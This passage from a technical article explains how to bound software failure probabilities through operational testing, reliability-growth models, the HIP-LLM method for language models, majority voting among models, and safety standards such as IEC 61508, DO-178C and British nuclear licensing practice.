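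Zhao wants each claim to name the users, the version of the service, and what counts as a demand and as a failure. His example is a customer-support service in which one demand is a whole conversation about a disputed bill. The operator will accept the service only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice, is below 2.5%. The service would not pass with an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. At the same failure rate, about 1,450 independent conversations would be enough to pass.

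The oracle for such a test is often another language model, because people cannot read every conversation. Zhao lists known biases of these judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own answers. He recommends having experts check a sample of the judgements, since agreement between several judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

### HIP-LLM: reliability over the next tasks

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call their method HIP-LLM, for hierarchical imprecise probability. They define the reliability of a language model as the probability that it completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a stated operational profile. If the model succeeds on each task with probability p, its reliability is pⁿ. A model that succeeds on 85% of tasks has about a 20% chance of completing ten in a row.

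The method divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It treats the domains as independent but lets results in one subdomain influence the estimates for others in the same domain. Each subdomain's success probability has a beta prior with mean μ and strength ν, which all the subdomains in a domain share. For given values of μ and ν, C successes in N tasks lead to an expected success probability of:

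(C + μν)/(N + ν)

Suppose μ is 0.85 and ν is 50, and the model succeeds on 60% of the tasks in one subdomain. If that is 6 tasks out of 10, the estimate is 81%, still close to the domain's average. If it is 600 out of 1,000, the estimate is 61%. Sharing information across subdomains in this way largely avoids the problem that finer divisions cause when each subdomain has a separate uniform prior.

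The mean μ and the strength ν are uncertain, so they have distributions too. μ has a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and ν has a gamma distribution with parameters c and d. The assessor gives each parameter a range instead of a single value. For example, to express an expected success rate of 80% to 90%, the assessor can set b to 2 and let a vary from 8 to 18. (The paper's example also lets b go up to 4, which extends the range down to 67%.) Setting d to 0.1 and letting c vary from 3 to 10 gives this belief the weight of 30 to 100 observed tasks. The computer updates many priors from within these ranges, weights the subdomains by the operational profile, and reports the highest and lowest results. Unlike conservative Bayesian inference, HIP-LLM uses only priors of this form.

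The experiments tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5) on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. The expected probability of succeeding on the next task was between 0.80 and 0.87 for all four models, with Sonnet 4.5 highest. These figures depend on an assumed operational profile, in which the researchers weighted each benchmark by its number of tasks, making coding 15% of use. They say this is a stand-in for real usage data. With those weights and the success rates the paper lists, GPT-4o would succeed on only 68% of tasks, which is below the reported range, so the paper's figures conflict here too.

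A simulation of 1,900 tasks tested the method's accuracy against a known success probability of 0.586.

| Method | Estimate with the correct profile | Estimate with benchmark sizes as the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Separate uniform priors | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Separate priors centred on the true values | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.574 to 0.582 | 0.571 to 0.575 |

HIP-LLM was no more accurate than the simplest method, but it showed how much the estimate depends on the prior. Two of the three results reported for HIP-LLM with ten times as many tasks cannot be right, because the median estimates lie outside their own 90% intervals. The experiments therefore demonstrate the calculation but do not show that it predicts failures in real use.

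Testing such predictions would require real usage data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT and to Clio, a system that collects statistics on people's tasks while protecting their privacy. These sources could supply the share of each kind of task, but an assessor would still need an oracle to measure how often the model fails at each kind.

HIP-LLM also requires each task to start in a new session, with no memory of earlier tasks. An AI agent that works through many steps breaks this assumption, since an early mistake affects the steps that follow. The whole job then has to count as one demand, which makes each test slower and more expensive.

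### Majority voting among three models

Tunctürk and colleagues used HIP-LLM to test whether several models together are more reliable than one. Their software looks up a chemical substance on a European Chemicals Agency page and returns its official hazard statements. An output is correct only if it contains exactly the listed statements, so correctness is unusually easy to judge. They ran each of nine substances ten times through each of three models, and lost 3 of the 270 calls to server errors. They then estimated the failure probability of each model alone and of a majority vote, assuming that 80% of demands involve substances with two or more hazard statements.

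| System | Failures | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.0005 to 0.0361 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 0.0822 to 0.1263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 0.3390 to 0.3769 |
| Majority vote, predicted from the three models | – | 0.0357 to 0.0620 |
| Majority vote, from the actual votes | 1 of 90 | 0.0120 to 0.0499 |

The predicted vote is better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. If the voting program fails with probability v, and at least two of the three models fail with probability Φ, the system's failure probability is:

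v + (1 − v)Φ

For substances with several hazard statements, the lower estimates of failure probability are 0.102 for Gemini and 0.423 for Qwen. If the two fail independently, both fail on 0.102 × 0.423 = 4.3% of demands and outvote GPT-5-mini even when it is right. The total failure probability also cannot be lower than v, the voting program's own failure probability, whatever the value of Φ. If the voting program failed on 5% of demands, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

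The votes did better than predicted, partly because Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run. The only wrong vote occurred when one of Gemini's calls was lost and the two remaining models had to agree. The prediction did not include that fallback rule.

These ranges are too narrow for the evidence behind them. Tunctürk and colleagues warn that ten runs on the same substance are not ten independent demands, so the 267 calls count as between 9 and 267 independent tests. The failures did cluster, with all of Gemini's coming from one substance. For GPT-5-mini, ninety independent demands without a failure would support a 95% upper bound of 3.3% on the failure probability, whereas nine would support only 28%. The nine substances were also not a random sample. An assessor can correct for this visible clustering by counting substances instead of calls, but can't do the same for the hidden correlation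 that Salako and Zhao analyse.

When the researchers repeated the analysis counting each substance as one test, the range was 0.004 to 0.335 for GPT-5-mini and 0.048 to 0.407 for the predicted vote. These ranges overlap too much to tell which is more reliable.

### Retraining and the idea of a fix

When conventional software fails, a developer changes a few lines and the rest of the program stays the same. Developers of a trained model more often add examples of the failure to the training data and retrain, which can change the model's behaviour on any input. The new version may handle the reported input correctly, still fail when somebody rephrases it, and start failing on a task that used to work. The Jelinski-Moranda model estimates the number of remaining faults, but that number has no clear meaning here because there are no separate faults to remove.

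Growth models can still describe a trend, as they did for Waymo's disengagements. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues knew of only one growth model designed for machine-learning software, a modified version of Musa-Okumoto. The forecasts of machine-learning outages mentioned earlier can help an operator plan staffing, but they cannot show whether the latest retraining improved the model.

Zhao cites two studies of language models that illustrate the risk. One found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart. The other compared several families of models and found that versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. A version with a higher benchmark score could therefore be less reliable for a user who cannot check the answers.

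The provider may also change the service without changing its name. Tunctürk and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash under names not tied to a dated version, so anyone repeating the test later may be testing different software. Zhao's definition of a version includes the system prompt, retrieved documents, filters and request routing, because a change to any of them can invalidate earlier results.

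Like any corrected program, a retrained model needs a new operational test. It also needs a separate test for the failure that prompted the retraining, using many realistic wordings of the same request. If 299 randomly chosen wordings produce no failure, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the model now fails on fewer than 1% of such wordings. A correct response to the original wording is poor evidence that the failure is fixed, because that wording may have been in the new training data. A filter that blocks a particular wrong answer, or a rule that passes one type of request to a person, is closer to a conventional correction. It leaves the model unchanged and affects only the inputs that trigger it, so testers can concentrate on those.

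## Choosing a method for a safety-critical system

An assessor can choose between a growth model and an operational test by answering five questions in order:

1. *Is the version frozen?* While developers are still changing the program, only a growth model can make use of failures from successive versions. Once the program is frozen, the main evidence should come from that version.
2. *Have there been enough failures to fit and check a model?* A first fit takes about 20 failures. The u-plot then needs about 30 predictions to reveal an error of a factor of two, so the log should contain about 50 failures.
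3. *Were the inputs representative?* Both methods need inputs that resemble real use. If testers chose hard cases, the results support a reliability figure only if the testers can reweight them.
4. *Is the target within reach?* Multiply the target by the number of demands or hours the project can run. The product must be at least 3 for 95% confidence, or 4.6 for 99%.
5. *Will the customer and regulator tolerate a known fault?* If they will, a failure lengthens the test of the same version. If they will not, the correction creates a new version that needs a test of its own.

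| Situation | Suitable method | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Program still changing, about 50 failures, realistic inputs | Growth model, checked with the u-plot | A forecast for planning tests and repairs |
| Program still changing, few failures, realistic inputs | Worst-case bound from the estimated number of faults | A rough upper limit on the average failure rate |
| Inputs chosen to expose faults | Neither method, unless testers can reweight the results | A list of faults to correct |
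| Frozen version, target within reach, no failures | Operational test | A figure for the safety case |
| Frozen version, one failure, fault tolerated | The same operational test with about 44% more demands | The same bound on the pfd |
| Frozen version, one failure, fault corrected | A further operational test, at least as long as the first | A figure for the corrected version |
| Frozen version, target out of reach | Operational test combined with other evidence, or more protection outside the software | A claim that depends mostly on the other evidence |
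| Existing product with a long service record | The record treated as an operational test, if it meets the same conditions | A figure for that version in the same kind of use |

### Three systems

A shutdown system has a target pfd of 0.001. Its software version is frozen and has failed too rarely for a growth model, and a risk assessment supplies realistic demands. Testing to the target is practical because 4,603 failure-free demands take 32 days on one simulator. The regulator will not license a system with a known fault. The right choice is therefore a failure-free operational test, with a rule agreed in advance for what happens after a failure.

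The schedule should allow for one failure. Under the rule that requires a 99% chance of 46 failure-free demands in service, one failure raises the total to 9,229 test demands, or 64 days on one simulator. If the software's true pfd is 0.0001, the extra time raises its chance of passing from 63% to 81%, even if correcting the fault does not lower the pfd.

Flight-control software might have a target of one failure in a billion hours. Ten test rigs running for a year provide about 88,000 hours. Multiplying those hours by the target rate gives 0.00009, far below the 3 needed for 95% confidence. Even if nothing failed, the test would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 34,000 times the target. A growth model cannot close that gap either. The manufacturer should still run the test, but most of the evidence has to come from the development process,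 proofs about the code and protection outside the software.

Service experience eventually provides better figures. In a mailing-list post, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) estimates that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have demonstrated about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. That rate is still ten times the target, and the evidence came only after the aircraft had entered service. Littlewood has heard a regulator say that it may be best not to fly on a new aircraft type until it has a few million failure-free hours. Three million such hours would support a rate of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour with 95% confidence.

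The command-and-control system described earlier was still failing about every 18 minutes after 130 failures. It is still being debugged and has no frozen version, so a growth model suits it if the inputs are realistic. If the customer wants a mean time to failure of one hour before a field trial, and the earlier trend continues, the system will need about 190 more hours of execution, which a project can plan for.

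If the requirement were 100 hours between failures, 300 failure-free hours of testing would be enough to demonstrate it with 95% confidence. But the trend implies that the software would need about 150 years of debugging to reach that level. Developers can see this from the growth model early enough to simplify or redesign the software.

### Which testing to do before the version is frozen

Choosing between debug and operational testing also means choosing how to improve the program. Frankl and colleagues compare the two methods by the probability of failure on demand (pfd) that remains after testers have corrected everything they found. They assume that every correction works and that the oracle detects every failure.

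Take a program with one fault of size q, and suppose that each debug test has a probability d of triggering it. After T tests, the expected pfd is:

debug testing: q(1 − d)ᵀ

operational testing: q(1 − q)ᵀ

When both kinds of test cost the same, debug testing is better if d is larger than q. If the fault causes failure on 0.1% of demands and on 1% of the tester's hard cases, debug testing remains better until each debug test costs about ten times as much as an operational one.

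When a program has several faults, the better testing method can change during testing. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one fault of size 0.001 and 19 faults of size 0.0001. The debug testers divide their tests equally among 20 subdomains, each containing one fault. A test in the large fault's subdomain triggers that fault 5% of the time, but a test in a small fault's subdomain triggers that fault only 0.001% of the time.

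| Tests run | Expected pfd after debug testing | Expected pfd after operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

After 400 tests, debug testing is slightly less likely than operational testing to have found any failure (64% against 69%), but it has produced the better program because it is more likely to have removed the large fault. By 10,000 tests, either method has almost certainly removed the large fault. Operational testing has also removed most of the small faults, while debug testing has found practically none of them. Frankl and colleagues describe this example as contrived and find it easier to construct the opposite case, in which debug testers find many failures but the program hardly improves because the faults they find almost never matter in use.

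Testers can also misjudge their chance of meeting a target if they look only at an average. In another example, one fault of size 0.01 and five of size 0.001 give a pfd of 0.015, and the target is 0.01. Testers can meet it by removing either the large fault or all five small ones. They have six tests. Debug testers aim one at each fault, and the test aimed at the large fault has a 1% chance of triggering it.

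| Testing method | Expected pfd | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 0.0144 | 5.8% |
| Debug, always triggers each small fault | 0.0099 | 100% |
| Debug, 70% chance of triggering each small fault | 0.0114 | 17.6% |
| Debug, 50% chance of triggering each small fault | 0.0124 | 4.1% |

Frankl and colleagues print 0.0010 for the second row, but the average must be 0.0099 because the large fault survives 99% of the time. A debug tester with remarkably good instincts, who finds each small fault half the time, leaves a better program on average than operational testing does. But this tester is less likely to meet the target, because missing one small fault is usually enough to fail.

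According to the analysis, it is better to start with debug tests and move to realistic inputs once the failures they find seem unlikely to occur in use. Nobody can calculate the best moment to switch, because it depends on the faults that remain. For a program that is already extremely reliable, debug testing is the only practical way to find more faults, but it cannot show how reliable the resulting program is.

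### From debugging to the final test

A project can use a growth model during development and a failure-free operational test at the end:

1. Developers review, analyse and debug the program without trying to measure its reliability.
2. Testers switch to demands drawn from the operational profile. Developers correct each fault, and the assessor fits a growth model to the log and checks its predictions.
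3. When the estimated pfd is low enough, the project freezes the version.
4. Testers run fresh demands on the frozen version, preferably with an independent team. Developers may have corrected the program to suit the old demands.
5. If the software fails, developers correct it and testers apply the agreed rule for the next test.

The growth model helps with the decision to freeze. The next table shows the chance of passing a 4,603-demand test without a failure for different values of the pfd at the freeze.

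| pfd when the version is frozen | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% |
| 0.0005 | 10% |
| 0.0002 | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 95% |

If the growth model still gives a pfd of 0.001, starting the final test now would almost certainly waste it. The model is less useful for confirming that the software is ready, because estimating a pfd of 0.0001 requires a few gaps of around 10,000 demands between failures, and observing them takes longer than the final test. Once failures are that rare, it is quicker to freeze the version and start the test.

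The safety case should not use the growth model's estimate as its reliability figure, even if the final test goes well, because only the final test is run on the program that will go into service.

### What DO-178C and IEC 61508 accept

The aviation standard DO-178C sorts software into levels by how serious its failure would be. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". An engineer therefore cannot use a Level A designation to justify entering 10⁻⁹ in a safety analysis. DO-178C also contains no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data such as defect detection rates, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

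Littlewood quotes a fuller wording from the standard's two most recent editions, according to which the methods do not give enough confidence "at the level required for this purpose". He suspects this means engineers could measure software reliability but know the result would fall far short of what aviation needs. If he is right, the objection is to claims of very high reliability and would not rule out an operational test for a modest target.

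IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is more open to statistics. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure probabilities. According to Daniels and Tudor, Part 3 recommends probabilistic testing and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, the strictest level. Annex D of Part 7 lists how much failure-free operation would support each level. The figures below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), the Indian adoption of the 2000 edition.

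| Level | pfd range | Demands for 95% / 99% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours for 95% / 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million / 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 / 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

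Daniels and Tudor's copy of the table from the 2010 edition gives 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. That must be a misprint, because it is less than the 3 × 10⁶ hours for 95%. The 2000 edition, which the IEC withdrew in April 2010, gives 4.6 × 10⁶ hours, in agreement with the formula.

The table's figures are for the strict end of each range. For example, 4,600 demands support a pfd of 0.001, the lowest in the SIL 2 range. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the lenient end, so its tables require a tenth of the evidence for the same level. By that standard, 4,600 demands would be just enough for SIL 3. A contract should therefore state the required pfd or failure rate as well as the level.

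Annex D of IEC 61508 is informative, so developers can comply with the standard without following it, and it restricts its techniques to people competent in statistics. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it implements, but the standard does not require developers to demonstrate that the software meets it. Developers can instead follow the methods recommended for the relevant safety integrity level. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated the required reliability to an assessor, although they think doing so should be routine.

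### Nuclear practice

British nuclear operators have to produce a probabilistic safety assessment, so they need a pfd for the software in a protection system. They justify that software through "production excellence", which concerns how well the manufacturer developed it, and "independent confidence building", which concerns checks made separately from that development. EDF Energy (2012) used both in the safety report for the UK EPR, a French reactor design, and included statistical testing. Kuball (2024), in slides for EDF Energy, describes statistical testing as a way for the licensee or its agent to build confidence in a particular application.

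Bishop and Povyakalo report that the Sizewell B test used 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 10⁻³, whereas Littlewood's figure, given earlier, was 46,000. The smaller number fits the plant's final target of 10⁻³, and the larger fits its original target of 10⁻⁴. For a replacement data processing and control system at Dungeness B, another British station, engineers used statistical testing to support a pfd below 10⁻² for the higher-integrity parts. Supporting that bound at 99% confidence takes only 459 failure-free demands.

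According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, the companies proposed 5,000 tests of the UK EPR on the real equipment and suggested investigating 50,000 on a simulator as research. The regulator still expected 50,000 tests. It also asked for an analysis of how many were reasonably practicable and a programme that would let testing start straight after factory acceptance tests, on the final version of the software. With 99% confidence, 5,000 demands without a failure support a pfd of about 0.0009, and 50,000 support about 0.00009. At ten minutes a demand, 50,000 tests take 347 days on one simulator, so the companies had to plan for them early.

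In addition to statistical testing, the companies planned to provide evidence from a static analysis of the application code and a check that the compiler had translated it correctly. The static analysis looked feasible, but they had not yet confirmed that it would work for all the code.

A good test result would not make up for a poor development process. In its assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, the Office for Nuclear Regulation notes significant shortfalls in the production excellence of the software platform against the expectations for the highest safety class. The company planned further work to correct them and was also developing a hardware-based secondary protection system, which reduces the plant's dependence on the software.

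British operators also apply statistical testing to "smart devices", instruments such as pressure sensors that contain software. According to REF 2021, a national assessment of university research, researchers first had to develop random simulations of reactor accidents and tests that sampled them properly, because existing software test methods did not meet the statistical requirements.

In 2026, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator, consulted on a draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The draft refers to the legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which was also the basis for the regulator's question about the number of tests for the UK EPR. Under this duty, meeting a numerical target does not by itself show that the operator has done enough. If the operator could afford a longer test that would add useful evidence,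 it should expect to explain why it did not run one.

The American examples described earlier, from the Advanced Test Reactor and the National Academies, come from research and advice rather than a licensing test. Neither establishes how many failure-free demands an American licensee would have to run.

### Claims from service experience

Manufacturers often want to reuse an existing product, such as an operating system, that has run for years without a known failure. This "proven in use" argument appeals to them because the product has already accumulated the operating hours. Daniels and Tudor report strong lobbying to let developers use software in safety-critical systems on the basis of its service history, even if it was not developed to a safety standard. They oppose the practice. By 2021, the American aviation body RTCA had directed a committee to prepare guidance on service history,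 commercial products and open-source software.

Söhnlein and Saglietti favour using operating records, particularly for components with a narrow function. In a project on automatic gear control, they first decide which function to assess and which inputs affect it. They then search the records for sequences of runs that do not depend on what happened before, and extract an independent sample that matches expected use. Finally, they check the sampled runs for failures and calculate a bound.

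This filtering can discard most of the record. In an example in Annex D, a program has completed 7.5 million runs, but the assessor estimates that only one in 100 meets the statistical conditions, leaving 75,000. At that ratio, getting the 46,050 qualifying runs needed for a bound of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence would require about 4.6 million recorded runs.

The same example shows how a long record can mislead. The assessor estimates that 4,000 different tests would cover the program completely, and calculates a chance of only 0.003% that the 75,000 runs missed any of them. But the calculation assumes all 4,000 are equally likely on every run. If one test occurs only once in 100,000 runs, the chance that the 75,000 runs missed it is 47%.

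Combining results for separate components also gives a weaker result for the whole system. Suppose a system fails if either of two components fails, and each has a bound of 0.0001 with 99% confidence. Adding the bounds gives 0.0002, but the combined confidence may be only 98%, because either bound could be wrong. With ten components, it may be only 90%. Söhnlein and Saglietti have developed a sharper method for components that work in parallel.

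Annex D permits assessors to add up experience from several sites if the software version is identical, the operational profile is similar and an effective system records failures. It considers the approach particularly suitable for operating systems, compilers and libraries. Ladkin found the annex an unhelpful guide, and he and Littlewood wrote a replacement setting out the conditions more fully. Together with the annex, their conditions imply that the records should show:

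- the exact version at each site, and the date of every change;
- the length of each run and the state of the software when it started;
- the inputs, including their timing, in enough detail to compare old and new use;
- every failure, including those that did no harm or that another failure concealed.

Harmless failures count because luck may have prevented an accident. If a faulty sensor briefly reports a high temperature and the safety function does not respond, the plant is unharmed, but the software has failed.

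Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. That is enough for 99% confidence by their table, which requires 46 million hours, but not by Annex D's, which requires 460 million. The larger difficulty is that the client can hardly show that future use will follow the same distribution as past use. The input to one run is everything the system receives, in order, from start-up to shutdown, and it is very unlikely that any such sequence has occurred twice.

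Part of the Linux kernel's memory keeps whatever it held before start-up, because the random number generator needs it. Successive runs therefore don't begin from the same defined state, and an assessor can't simply assume they are independent.

Incomplete reporting weakens the evidence further. If users of this operating system report only one failure in ten, 100 million hours without a reported failure provide only as much evidence as 10 million hours of perfect observation. The 99% confidence bound rises from 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is no longer within the range for SIL 3.

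Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new uses of a program must be identical, not just similar. In their example, one combination of inputs puts a program into a maintenance mode, where it no longer performs its safety function. The supplier leaves that mode out of its records because it is not normal use. If the combination occurs on one demand in 10,000 in the new application, it adds 0.0001 to the pfd, however long the old record is.

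An assessor does not need identical use if the differences are known and limited. The methods for adjusting a test to a new profile can account for a class of demands that becomes more common or that nobody has tried, but not for a difference that nobody has noticed, such as an undocumented maintenance mode. A service claim is therefore easiest to defend for a simple device that restarts in a known state, has few inputs and will do the same job in the new plant. An operating system has none of these advantages, although Annex D includes it among the products for which it recommends the method.
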